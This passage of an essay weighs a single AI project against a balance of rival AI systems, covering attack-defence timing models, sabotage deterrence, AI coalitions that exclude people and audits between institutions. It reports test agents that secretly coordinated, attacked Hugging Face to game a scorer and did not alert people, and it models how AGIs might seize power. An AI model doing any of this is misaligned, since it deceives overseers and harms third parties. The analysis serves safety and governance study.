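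Shared errors would weaken one of the checks Naam hopes for, in which developers use each other's AIs to check their own. Suppose an AI makes 100 dangerous mistakes in a large engineering project, and a second AI that misses 10% of mistakes reviews the work. If the two have unrelated blind spots, 10 mistakes get through. If the reviewer shares the first AI's blind spots for half of the mistakes, it misses all 50 of those and 10% of the other 50, so 55 get through. The people in charge will see work that two systems have approved. Gradient Institute warns that such failures are hard to notice because every agent confidently gives the same answer and none raises an alarm.

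A third AI with the same blind spots would catch only 4 or 5 of the remaining 55 mistakes. A much weaker reviewer with different blind spots could do better. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the majority vote of people working without the AI was right on about 29% of the questions that the AI got wrong. A person who caught 30% of the remaining mistakes would find 16 or 17, but would also raise some false alarms. People's ability to catch mistakes that AIs miss is a better reason to keep them in the process than their average accuracy, but only if they judge for themselves. Gradient Institute similarly recommends using human review and rule-based checks alongside AI judges with different training, and acknowledges that this diversity may reduce consistency and efficiency somewhat.

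### What one centre could do better

A single project would have one system to verify. Every available safety researcher could examine it, and fixing a flaw would fix it everywhere. Ten competing companies would split those researchers among them and keep some of their methods secret, and someone would have to recheck each company's system after every update. If one bad system is enough to cause a disaster, building only one could make people much safer.

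A single project could also stop without having to trust others to do the same. Goertzel describes a proposal by Anthropic to preserve the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Well-resourced laboratories in several countries would agree to stop under the same conditions, and each would be able to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic compared this to arms-control treaties, but conceded that those took decades to build and that there isn't that much time for AI. Even if ten laboratories were each 90% likely to keep such an agreement, independently of one another, there would be only a 35% chance that all of them did.

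Competition puts developers under the most pressure to rush the decisions where delay matters most. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November 2026 that the company did not expect it to be safe for its AI, Claude, to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding. A company that acts on this judgement risks falling behind one that doesn't. A project with no rivals could supervise every step, however long it took.

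Ball describes the same pressure throughout the economy, where owners would have a strong incentive to remove human managers who only slowed their companies down. People could lose control of commerce this way even if no AI rebelled and no owner wanted that result. Ball rejects this future and does not argue for a singleton. But his example supports the case for one, because an authority without competitors could insist on keeping people in charge and accept lower output.

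One argument for a single AI is that it would have no rival AIs to fight. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that people might be civilian casualties in a long conflict between superintelligences, and that if such conflict were likely enough, taking the one-time risk of a single system could be safer.

The comparison depends heavily on time. Suppose that a single system is 90% likely to be aligned, and that a world of rivals has a 1% chance each year of a war that destroys humanity. Leaving other dangers aside, the cumulative risk of war would pass the single system's 10% risk after 11 years. If the annual chance of war were 0.1%, this would take more than a century. But if the single system were only 10% likely to be aligned, even a 1% annual chance of war would take about 230 years to add up to the same 90% risk. The case for one system is therefore stronger if alignment is nearly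 solved. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless has more reason to preserve rival powers, or to build no such systems at all.

One centre could also restrict access to dangerous abilities. If one person in a million would build a biological weapon given a capable enough assistant, a group of 10,000 users chosen at random has about a 1% chance of including such a person. A billion users would include about 1,000. Background checks would reduce the smaller group's risk further, but nobody could run them on a billion people.

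Naam answers that every technology has caused damage, and that the proposed controls themselves raise the risk of totalitarianism. He adds that many current cyberattacks use closed commercial models whose safeguards the attackers have bypassed, so keeping a model closed doesn't prevent its misuse. That objection is fair, but a company that discovers misuse can block the account or repair its safeguards, while nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Goertzel argues against OpenAI's hope of biasing models towards defence, noting that whoever holds a model's weights can train its defensive habits away. His point applies at least as strongly to open-weight models.

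Goertzel objects that central control may be impossible. Anyone who wants to monitor AI development has to assume that it needs data centres large enough for inspectors to find. He is building a system called Hyperon that should run on networks of ordinary computers with no central owner. If it becomes as capable as he hopes, inspectors will have no large installation to watch. This would defeat a plan for a single project, but it would also leave people with no obvious way to stop a decentralised system that turned out to be dangerous.

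### Handing over to a better decision-maker

The arguments so far for one centre concern how to build and contain AI. A more ambitious argument, that a well-aligned AI would govern better than people do, attracted wide attention in late 2026.

Scott Alexander's *Against Against Handover* (2026) distinguishes two positions that critics often confuse. Successionists want AIs to replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even at humanity's expense. Handoverists want to put human interests first, but think aligned AIs in control might serve those interests best. Alexander finds handoverism plausible. In his view, the state exists to provide services such as public order and coordination. If robots collected rubbish more safely than people, cities would use robots, and he sees no reason in principle to treat legislators differently.

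Alexander's first argument starts from the same fear as Naam's. Democracy survives partly because a would-be tyrant needs workers to run the economy and soldiers to keep control, and most of them believe in democracy. AI could replace both. A president who commanded the automated army could stage a coup at any time. If orders also needed the consent of the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, they and the president could agree to share power. Alexander considers having a majority of voters approve each order with private digital keys, but doubts that anyone will do it. He concludes that the AI soldiers themselves should be loyal to democracy rather than to any person or group.

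This weakens Naam's appeal to history. Plural societies have lasted in a world where rulers depended on the cooperation of millions of people. If rulers stop needing that cooperation, past success is a poorer guide to the future, and simply having many companies and AI models may not restore that dependence.

Alexander imagines an election in which one candidate is a perfectly aligned AI that is more intelligent than its opponents, cannot lie and wants only to serve the public. He asks whether readers would vote for it. This is a fair question about values, and anyone who would refuse has to explain what a human president adds. But the example assumes that the AI is aligned, which is what voters would have most trouble finding out, because a misaligned AI that wanted power would campaign in exactly the same way.

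Another of his proposals would give each citizen an AI representative that learns their political views, negotiates with everyone else's representatives and votes as the citizen would with more time and knowledge. The citizen could overrule it. This would hand much of the work of government to AIs, but it would create millions of centres of power instead of one. Handoverism therefore doesn't require a singleton, although the strongest of Alexander's five proposals, as Parekh summarises it, has a godlike AI arrange the world as it sees fit.

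Nobody has reliable figures on how many people hold such views. Parekh reports an estimate by the scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the laboratories accepts some version of them, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside the laboratories. The estimate is an impression from her first weeks in San Francisco, which she spent talking to people in and around the laboratories, not the result of a survey. It also includes people who are merely resigned to a handover as a way to avoid something worse. Teslo herself thinks the promised utopia looks much closer to a dystopia.

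Executives have publicly rejected the idea of turning over governance to AI. In NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* (2026), Amodei calls it "a terrible idea" in response to an Axios report that the view was common inside Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026).

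Rejecting a handover is easier than describing a stable alternative. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz believes Amodei's denial is consistent with his earlier statements, but wonders what democratic control would mean in practice. Except for not building superintelligence, every alternative he has seen looks to him either worse than a handover or too unstable to last.

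One alternative Mowshowitz discusses comes from the researcher Boaz Barak. People would use AI to monitor other AI and would keep the aligned systems far enough ahead that misaligned ones never became strong enough to endanger the world. This resembles the case in which an aligned majority contains the rest, where ten systems did better than one. Mowshowitz objects that it would require a cap on the pace of progress, which Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce. A cap would also require a kind of authority over every developer that a plural world lacks.

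### Legitimacy, control and lock-in

Amodei's main objection to government by AI would apply even if the AI governed well. Defenders of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. Amodei doubts this, but says even if it were true, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. Ball makes a similar point about individuals. He keeps his standing as a citizen even if his neighbour has better judgement, and he sees no reason why a more intelligent machine should take it from him.

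These objections are weakest against AI representatives that citizens can overrule and strongest against an AI ruler that nobody can remove. An elected AI president falls between the two. Voters could legally dismiss it after one term, but if it also commanded the army and ran the economy, they would be relying on it to comply.

A single project also has to belong to somebody. Naam describes the builders of a singleton as the most trustworthy people, who also happened to get there first. A race rewards speed, so the winners would be the most trustworthy only by luck. Goertzel adds that an AI aligned with its developer may serve a company's profits or one country's interests rather than humanity. Sharing control among a few people doesn't remove this danger, because they can collude, as in Alexander's example of the president, the Speaker and the military chiefs.

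Alexander argues that trusting AI soldiers who believe in democracy isn't fundamentally different from trusting human soldiers, "just more final". But that finality is an important difference because it creates the problem of lock-in. A human army's beliefs change gradually as old soldiers retire and young ones join, without any one person deciding what those beliefs will be. An AI army would keep whatever understanding of democracy its developers gave it, including any mistakes, unless someone had the power to change it, and whoever had that power could make the army loyal to themselves.

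## Would a balance of power among AI systems last, and would it protect people?

A balance of power protects only those who are part of it. The European governments that divided up Africa around the time of the Berlin Conference of 1884–85 mostly avoided fighting one another over the continent, but no African ruler took part in the conference, and Africans gained nothing from this peace. Rival AI systems could likewise hold one another in check for a very long time while people had no say in what the systems did. Having many centres of power can keep people safe only if the balance among the AI systems lasts and people are part of it.

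### A race between attack and defence

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a model of how one AGI might end up without rivals. They assume that AGIs seek power, and that the first one will want to disable any other that could later get in its way. The second will expect this and prepare a defence. If the attack comes before the defence is ready, only the first AGI survives. The model uses four lengths of time:

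- Takeoff time is how long a new AGI needs before it is acting freely on its own goals and can plan an attack or a defence.
- Lag time is the gap between the start of the first AGI's takeoff and the start of the second's.
- Attack time is how long an AGI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time is how long an AGI needs after takeoff to plan a defence and put it in place.

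Counting from the start of the first AGI's takeoff, there is a single winner if:

takeoff time + attack time < lag time + takeoff time + defence time

Takeoff time is on both sides, so it cancels out:

attack time < lag time + defence time

Suppose the lag is 15 days, an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 10. If takeoff lasts 10 days, the defence is ready on day 35 and the attack comes on day 40. If takeoff lasts 100 days, those dates become day 125 and day 130, so the defence is still five days early. In this model, a slow takeoff has no effect on how many AGIs survive, though it might give people more time to react.

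Takeoff time cancels out only if it is the same for both AGIs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that alignment might make a system slightly less capable than its rivals, an effect called the alignment tax. If the second developer in the example spent six extra days on safety tests, its system's defence would be ready on day 41, one day after the attack. A balance of power could therefore fail because one developer was more careful than the other.

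Nobody knows these times exactly, so the model can also treat them as normally distributed. Suppose the lag, attack and defence times average 15, 30 and 10 days, each with a standard deviation of 3. Lag plus defence minus attack then averages −5 days, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 3² + 3²), or about 5.2. The attacker wins if the result is above zero, which has a probability of about 17%. The chance rises steeply with the lag:

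| Average lag | Chance of a single winner |
|---|---|
| 5 days | 0.2% |
| 10 days | 3% |
| 15 days | 17% |
| 20 days | 50% |
| 25 days | 83% |
| 30 days | 97% |

These times are invented, and the steepness comes partly from assuming they are known to within a few days. If the standard deviation of the lag were 10 days instead of 3, an average lag of 15 days would give a 32% chance of a single winner.

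The inequality favours the attacker, because the defender has to make up for its late start. If defence takes longer than attack, or if the lag alone is longer than the attack, a single winner is certain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would prefer several survivors, but they tentatively argue that both conditions are fairly likely. In one of their examples, someone who expects the lag to last months, but attacks and defences to take days, assigns at least a 92% chance to a single winner.

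They base their view of attack and defence on cybersecurity. An attacker needs only one flaw the defender has missed. If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, there is only a 1% chance that the defender has fixed the one the attacker found. The defender gains the advantage only by finding nearly all the flaws. This fits Naam's forecast that attacks will get worse before defenders catch up, but an AGI might not survive that long.

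More capable AGIs could make the balance less stable. They might attack and defend in hours instead of weeks, while the lag would still depend partly on how fast companies can raise money and build data centres. Slowing the AGIs down has the opposite effect. In another of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, attack takes 100 days, defence takes 50 and the lag is 51, so the attacker wins by a day. If scarce resources made attack and defence each take 50% longer but the lag stayed at 51 days, the defence would be ready 24 days before the attack.

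### How far ahead is the leader?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the lag to shrink as more developers compete, because the new developers fill the gaps between levels of capability. Unpredictable jumps in capability would lengthen it.

Public comparisons of AI models are a poor guide to this lag because they cover only released models, and a company may be using a more capable one internally. More importantly, the lag that matters is between two developers' first power-seeking AGIs, and nobody can measure that yet. Even a lag of two or three months would be decisive if an attack took 30 days.

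Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, expects several AI powers to survive. His reasons include the narrow gaps between competitors, physical limits on how fast anyone can add hardware, and diminishing returns to intelligence (a system twice as intelligent achieves less than twice as much). Such limits would make it harder for the leader to pull away by improving itself, and they are good reasons to doubt that the first AGI will win automatically. However, a leader doesn't need to be vastly more intelligent if its attack can succeed before anyone else is ready.

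### When an AGI would choose to attack

The simple model makes eight assumptions. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein drop the first four in turn and discuss the others more briefly.

| Assumption | What changes without it |
|---|---|
| The leader can only attack and the follower can only defend | Little, because the leader still gains most from attacking and the follower still needs to defend itself |
| Each acts as soon as it can | The leader attacks only if the likely gain is worth the risk |
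| Each knows which of them is ahead | Both have more reason to defend |
| There are only two AGIs | A single winner has to defeat every rival |
| Timing alone decides who wins | Luck plays a part, and the course of takeoff can matter |
| They meet only once | Later conflicts could undo the first result |
| Neither knows what the other has chosen | The leader has to consider how its plans affect the follower's |
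| They do not bargain | Trade could give the leader a reason to keep the peace |

If an AGI can choose, it will weigh what it could gain against what it could lose. With *p* as its own estimate of its chance of success, it attacks if:

*p* × value of victory + (1 − *p*) × value of a failed attack > value of not attacking

Suppose an AI system values victory at 100, coexistence at 60 and a failed attack at 0. It would then attack only if it thought its chance of success was above 60%. If it valued a failed attack at 50 instead, it would attack at any chance above 20%. At 17%, it would hold back in both cases. But if failure were no worse than coexistence, any chance of success would be enough for it to attack.

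This suggests two ways to prevent an attack without changing how fast anyone can attack or defend. One is to make a failed attack worse for the attacker, for example through trade that would stop after an attack. The other is to make winning less attractive, perhaps by building AGIs that care little about the distant future. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think such measures may be more feasible than changing the attack, defence or lag times directly. But they require developers to shape an AGI's values reliably, and a developer who can do that has already solved part of the alignment problem.

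Having more rivals also helps, because an attacker has to divide its resources among them, and rivals with different weaknesses require different attacks. But their distance from the leader matters. In the first example, a rival 15 days behind has an 83% chance of surviving, while one 30 days behind has only a 3% chance. A long list of AI developers may therefore protect people much less than one close competitor would. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that more projects make it harder for people to agree not to build AGI at all, which may cancel out the benefit.

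The assumption that there is only one conflict matters most for whether a balance would last, because it implies that a successful defence is permanent. If each new generation of AI led to another conflict with a 17% chance of a single winner, the chance of a single winner emerging within five generations would be about 60%.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments might maintain a balance themselves by threatening any AI project that came close to dominance. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that restrained the nuclear powers. If one country were about to build a superintelligence, its rivals would have a strong reason to stop the project, because they would be in danger whether that country controlled the system or lost control of it.

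Possible responses range from spying and covert interference to open cyberattacks, attacks on data centres and wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think that MAIM already describes the situation between the AI superpowers, because a project is much easier to sabotage than to protect. For example, a country could put its data centres deep underground, but building them would take three to five times as long and could cost several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still damage the project.

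They use the same reasoning against a national project to build superintelligence first. Satellites would easily spot such a project, and rivals would have no reason to wait for it to finish. This is a reason not to race to create a single centre of power, even if one would be safer once it existed.

To make MAIM stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to be clear about which responses they would use and when, build data centres far from cities, and reach understandings not to fortify them, much as a 1972 treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles. Inspections would help states tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades, but it could delay superintelligence while states worked out how to verify each other's projects.

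The idea resembles an earlier proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. In *TIME* in 2023, he called for an international halt to frontier AI development and said countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. His plan would stop everyone well before superintelligence, while MAIM lets development continue until someone comes too close to it.

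Critics doubt that anyone could tell when a rival had come too close to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes this its main objection. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, which doesn't necessarily represent the institute's views, examines the problem in more detail. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as a red line. He expects that such research would take months to produce a superintelligence and would be visible to rivals. But progress might be too fast for them to respond. AI also already does part of the research, so progress might come in steps too small for any one of them to justify an attack. A model's abilities can also grow after training in ways its developers don't foresee.

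Inspections would make the red line easier to monitor. But the argument is circular, according to the MIRI essay, because states would use the threat of sabotage to get inspections, and without inspections they wouldn't know when to carry out the threat.

The essay also argues that sabotage probably can't stop a project. Developers can restore a version of the model from before the damage, and an attack on hardware is unlikely to reach most of it. Even Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In tabletop exercises the author took part in, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but didn't stop either.

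A few games are weak evidence about real governments. Still, an outcome like this might be enough to preserve a balance of power, even though it would be a failure for anyone who wants to prevent superintelligence. In the lag-attack-defence model, sabotaging only the leader delays its takeoff and shortens the lag. If a project 15 days ahead lost 20 days, it would fall 5 days behind. If both projects lost 20 days, the leader would keep its 15-day advantage and the balance would be no safer.

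The stakes also make a limited threat less convincing. A government that expects to dominate the world, or fears that a rival will, may accept a delay and continue. Stronger deterrence would have to threaten things unrelated to AI, which would increase the risk of war. The essay therefore recommends setting red lines at earlier, more visible stages, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres.

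*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers the critics by repeating that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. That seems likely, but a government willing to act might still act at the wrong time, and the conflict might not stay limited.

### A balance that leaves people out

People are part of the balance in MAIM because governments make the threats, but the lag-attack-defence model doesn't include people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn against applying the model to a conflict between people and AGIs, because people have no takeoff or lag time and disempowering humanity would be more like a conventional war than a cyberattack.

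Yudkowsky thinks that a balance among superintelligences would exclude people. Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of Quora, asked on Twitter for the strongest arguments against the possibility that widely available AI systems, or people using them, would balance one another well enough to maintain the law. Yudkowsky replied that superintelligences would form a natural coalition, with "a balance of power among them, but not with us in it", because they could make reliable agreements with one another that they couldn't make with people.

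He gave two examples of how AI systems might come to trust one another. They could build a new AI together that both sides trusted to carry out their agreement, or they could make what he called a logical handshake. Roughly, each system examines how the other makes decisions and confirms that the other will keep its promise if it keeps its own. People can't take part in such a handshake because nobody can show an AI the complete workings of their brain.

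D'Angelo answered with a comparison to lawyers. Prosecutors and defence lawyers share a professional language and deal with one another far more often than with the citizens they represent. They could work together against those citizens, yet the legal system mostly works. Yudkowsky objected that lawyers couldn't easily exterminate everyone else. D'Angelo thought they wouldn't want to even if they could, since it would make their own lives worse and go against their values.

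Yudkowsky accepted this about many lawyers, but said that building even one AGI with such values was the alignment problem itself. Without such an AGI, the coalition would have no practical reason to protect people. It might have reasons to remove them, because they could build competing superintelligences or were using resources it wanted. D'Angelo doubted that this would require killing everyone. He said he might kill an ant in his house, but wouldn't spend time trying to kill all the ants outside.

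The comparison with lawyers shows that people can benefit from rivalry between specialists who understand one another better than they understand their clients. But lawyers are citizens who need paying clients, and the police can arrest them. A superintelligence might have none of these reasons to behave well. The example of the ants is not very reassuring either, because people usually build roads without checking for ants.

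Yudkowsky's argument also has a weak point in its assumption that the systems can trust each other. A modern AI consists of billions of numbers that even its developers can't fully interpret, so a rival may not be able to verify its intentions. The AI could also present a false copy of itself for inspection. Two systems of different designs would probably find it harder to verify each other's intentions than two copies of the same model would. And an AI that joined a coalition against people would have to consider what its partners might do to it once people were gone.

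However, AI systems that can't cooperate can still endanger people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect AGIs to have trouble making peace for much the same reason, because the leader could still gain by attacking after a deal. People may be caught in wars between AI systems that can't make reliable deals, or lose out in agreements between systems that can. People are best off if the systems can make deals and some of the powerful ones insist on including people, but that again requires at least some aligned AIs.

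The online essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers a world in which several governments each control a superintelligence. After discussing it with readers, its author concluded that people could survive if there were only a handful of these systems. People would have a place in the balance of power because each system would answer to a human government. This arrangement depends on every government keeping control of its system, and it protects people from their own government only if they have some other power over that government.

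### Reasons to keep the peace

People might still make peace with AI systems that are not aligned. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* considers AI systems with different goals from people and about as much power as humanity. Goldstein points out that most conflicts do not end in war, because war destroys things both sides want.

Suppose people and AI systems are disputing resources worth 100. Each side has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 10. War is then worth 40 to each, so both would prefer any division that gave each more than 40. Goldstein looks at why they might still fail to agree.

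The two sides may misjudge their chances of winning. If each side in the example thinks it has a 70% chance, each expects to gain 60 from war, and no division of 100 can give both that much. Goldstein expects such mistakes because AI capabilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought this kind of war before, and people and AI systems may interpret the same evidence differently.

This creates a problem for a suggestion in his paper with Kirk-Giannini that AGIs might attack less often if they knew less about their rivals' capabilities. Secrecy could make a strong attacker more cautious, but it is a risky way to keep the peace because it could also make a weak attacker overconfident or prevent two sides from agreeing on terms that would have suited both.

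The balance may also shift. Suppose people have a 70% chance of winning a war today but will have only a 20% chance in a year, because the AI systems are improving. War today is worth 60 to people and 20 to the AI systems. In a year, the AI systems could expect 70 from a war, so people could get at most 30 in a peaceful deal. Both sides would do better than war today if the AI systems promised to leave people 70 permanently and kept 30. But the AI systems would have a reason to break that promise once they were stronger, so people might start the war now, even if the AI systems had done nothing hostile.

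A third difficulty is keeping a war limited. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's civilians and cities or respect a border because each has its own to protect. AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory, which would make such limits harder to agree on.

To address these causes, Goldstein suggests that people could measure AI capabilities better, cap their growth, and design AI systems that interpret information more as people do. He also suggests giving the systems territory or a role in democratic politics. With the legal scholar Peter Salib, he has argued for giving AI systems basic rights such as owning property and making contracts. A system that could pursue its goals by trading with people would risk losing that trade if it went to war with them.

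Trade can benefit a party that is worse at everything, as long as the other party's time is better spent elsewhere, but it doesn't guarantee peace. If an AI gains 5 units a year from trading with people and would gain 20 by taking their land and energy, trade alone won't protect them unless the AI would lose a lot in a war. Giving AI systems rights could also let them gain wealth and power faster than people could respond. These proposals are most convincing for systems about as powerful as humanity, and Goldstein acknowledges that models of war don't apply to dramatically stronger systems.

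### What AI agents have done so far

Some experiments show how cooperation between AI systems can harm people even when the systems aren't hostile to them. In simulations that Emilio Calvano and three other economists published in 2020, simple learning programs set prices for competing sellers. The programs learned to charge more than they would have under normal competition, even though they couldn't communicate and nobody told them to cooperate. When one program cut its price, the others cut theirs for a while and then gradually raised them again. Sara Fish and two colleagues later found that language models also set high prices, and that small changes to their instructions affected how high the prices were.

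The customers in these markets paid for an arrangement they had no part in, which is the position Yudkowsky fears for humanity. The programs reached that arrangement without a logical handshake. But these were simulated markets with only a few sellers, and a seller needs its customers to have money to spend. Pricing experiments show that rivalry between AI systems may not protect people from exploitation, but they provide much less evidence about whether AI systems would join together to take over.

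A larger and less controlled case occurred in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the incident for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI risks. They worked at OpenAI for six days and had access to more than a thousand transcripts. OpenAI could remove private information from their report, but they said they had noted every removal that was important to their conclusions.

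OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test their hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. It accidentally gave many of them impossible tasks. While looking for ways to cheat, some discovered that they could communicate, and about 1,200 eventually used an unauthorised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, including more than 90% of those active on the board during the main attack. They mainly aimed to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could get a passing score on tasks they couldn't complete. An AI-assisted analysis of a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 21 in helping other agents or the group.

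The agents achieved things together that Wijk and colleagues think they probably couldn't have done alone. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Others volunteered for experiments that could ruin their chances of success but would give the rest useful information. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them.

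The agents did not always coordinate well. They ignored requests to wait and sometimes undid one another's work. One announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object before going ahead. Another trusted a signed message without checking the signature. But the agents also had some success managing shared work. When one stopped responding, another waited, announced that it would take over the job, and did so after nobody objected. The first agent later returned and thanked the second.

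The agents also had some influence on each other's ethics. One considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked the other agents for permission. Another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get information), and the first agent dropped the idea. One AI did check another in this case, but the objection stopped only the email and not the attack. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. The investigators found only one that refused to take part at all.

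None of the agents is known to have told a human. A search of the transcripts found only three to six that considered raising an alarm. Some thought that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. One agent that found exposed security information asked for urgent help in containing the problem on the same message board where agents were organising the attack.

One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. The incident is strong evidence that separating agents and running many of them does not by itself create checks, because these agents went from isolation to a joint attack in about three days without any person planning it.

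The incident is much weaker evidence about a balance between rivals. The agents came from one company and ran on a small number of models, and many had the same reason to cheat, so they had little to fight over. Copies of one model may also be able to predict each other more easily than different models can. Agents that worked for competing companies might have exposed the attack to gain an advantage. The investigators also found little sign that the agents wanted to deceive people, as opposed to automated checks, so the incident was not an attempt by AI systems to take power from humanity.

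The incident is relevant to the hope that a few aligned AIs could protect people from many misaligned ones. The agent that refused to join was right about the attack and had a chance to warn someone. It only withdrew, and hundreds of others continued the attack. Its refusal could have protected Hugging Face only if it had also tried to report the attack and OpenAI had given it a way to reach a person who could stop the others.

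## How could institutions of people and AIs check one another?

The agent that refused to help attack Hugging Face couldn't report the others to anyone able to stop them. People who want to restrain someone powerful face the same difficulty, and drafters of constitutions have long tried to solve it. James Madison, defending the proposed United States Constitution in *Federalist No. 51* (1788), argued that a government can't rely on the virtue of its officials, so each branch needs the legal means to resist the others and a personal motive to use them. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. He also wanted the members of each branch to depend as little as possible on the other branches for their jobs and salaries.

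Madison's argument supplies three requirements for a check: independence, authority and motive. AI makes two more especially important, because software is hard to see into and works very fast. A working check on AI therefore has to pass five tests:

- **Independence.** The checker's judgement and survival do not depend on the body it checks.
- **Information.** The checker can find out what that body is doing, including what it would rather hide.
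- **Authority.** The checker can block or reverse an action, or can make someone else do so.
- **Motive.** The checker has more to gain from using its authority than from keeping quiet.
- **Speed.** The checker can act before the harm becomes permanent.

A check that fails any one of the five tests is useless. If a check had a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, it would have only a 59% chance of passing all five.

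### Giving AI systems offices

The usual way to align a language model is to train it on people's ratings of its answers. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. They propose "institutional alignment", which relies on roles and rules more than on the character of each agent. In their view, a courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined positions, whoever fills them. AI agents would need similar positions and procedures for delegating tasks and verifying decisions.

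Branches of government would have their own AIs, built around values such as transparency and due process, to check the AIs of companies and of other branches. A court's AI might examine whether an executive agency's risk scores meet constitutional standards. Companies' AIs would check the government's in return.

The best argument for using AI here is that it can give officials the information and speed they need to oversee other AI systems. Evans and colleagues ridicule the idea of the US securities regulator hiring business graduates with spreadsheets to catch collusion among AI trading platforms. They have a point, because officials can't restrain a system if they can't follow what it is doing.

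The proposal is weaker on independence. Evans and colleagues write that an agent's identity matters less than its ability to fill its role, but human courtrooms work partly because different people fill the roles. If the judge, prosecutor and defense lawyer were all copies of one model, a defendant would have little reason to feel protected by the separation of their roles.

Separate roles don't guarantee a motive to check one another either. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) discuss a programming system in which one agent plans, another writes the code and a third reviews it. They don't count it as a society because all three agents serve the same goal, whereas each member of a society could pursue its own objective even against the wishes of the others. The reviewer may still catch many bugs, but it has no reason to resist a project that is harmful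 as a whole unless it answers to someone outside the team.

### One audit, step by step

Evans and colleagues give the example of a labour department whose AI audits a company's hiring system. This example shows how the five tests work in practice. Suppose a retailer uses AI to choose which applicants to interview, and 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply in one month. The AI first rejects applications that look unsuitable, leaving 600 men and 360 women. It then invites half of each group, or 300 men and 180 women.

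A working audit might go like this:

1. The department orders the company to hand over every application and decision from that month.
2. Its AI compares the results. The company invited 30% of the men and 18% of the women, so the women's rate was 60% of the men's. US regulators have traditionally treated a figure below 80% as a warning sign.
3. The gap might have a legitimate explanation, so the auditor resubmits applications to the hiring system with one detail changed, such as the applicant's first name, and records whether the decision changes.
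4. The company responds, perhaps using its own AI to look for mistakes in the audit.
5. An official hears both sides and can suspend the hiring system and order the company to reconsider rejected applicants. The company can appeal to a court.

The third step can reveal faults that nobody intended. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes how Amazon found that its recruiting tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in the name of a chess club. The tool had learned from past hiring in a male-dominated industry, and Amazon abandoned it.

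Now suppose the department's AI and the retailer's AI run on the same base model. The auditor would still find the gap between 30% and 18%, because that takes only simple arithmetic. But if the company says that the rejected women were less qualified, the auditor has to read their applications and judge whether this is true. If the base model undervalues people who took time off to raise children, both systems will probably make the same mistake, and the auditor will accept the explanation. To reduce the risk of this correlated failure, the department could use a different model, or ask experienced recruiters to judge a sample of applications without seeing either AI's scores.

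The audit can also fail if the auditor sees only what the company supplies. The retailer might hand over records from the second stage alone, which would accurately show that it invited half of the men and half of the women at that stage. A good auditor might wonder why the file contained so few women, but it couldn't find the missing applications by analysing the ones it had. The department would need information that the retailer doesn't control, such as copies that applicants sent in or the results of test applications that the department submitted.

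Finally, the audit might find the problem when nobody has the power to act on it. At the men's rate, the company would have invited 120 more women to interview that month. If the same thing happens every month and the finding is published but not acted on, 1,440 women will miss an interview in a year. A department that can act, but slowly, is only somewhat better. If the audit takes a minute but the hearing takes 18 months, 2,160 women will miss an interview in that time. The department could avoid this by suspending suspicious systems before the hearing, but this would sometimes stop a fair one.

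What the AI auditor learns to do depends on how the department rewards it. An AI trained to complete as many audits as possible may learn to approve companies quickly, while one trained to find violations may learn to make accusations. Human investigators could recheck a random sample of both approvals and accusations and reward the AI only when it was right.

The company's right to check the audit matters too, because a government could use audits to punish firms that support the opposition. But a rich company might have a much better AI than the department and use it to raise more plausible objections than the department could answer. The court would then need enough expertise of its own to tell which side was right.

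### Four layers of defence

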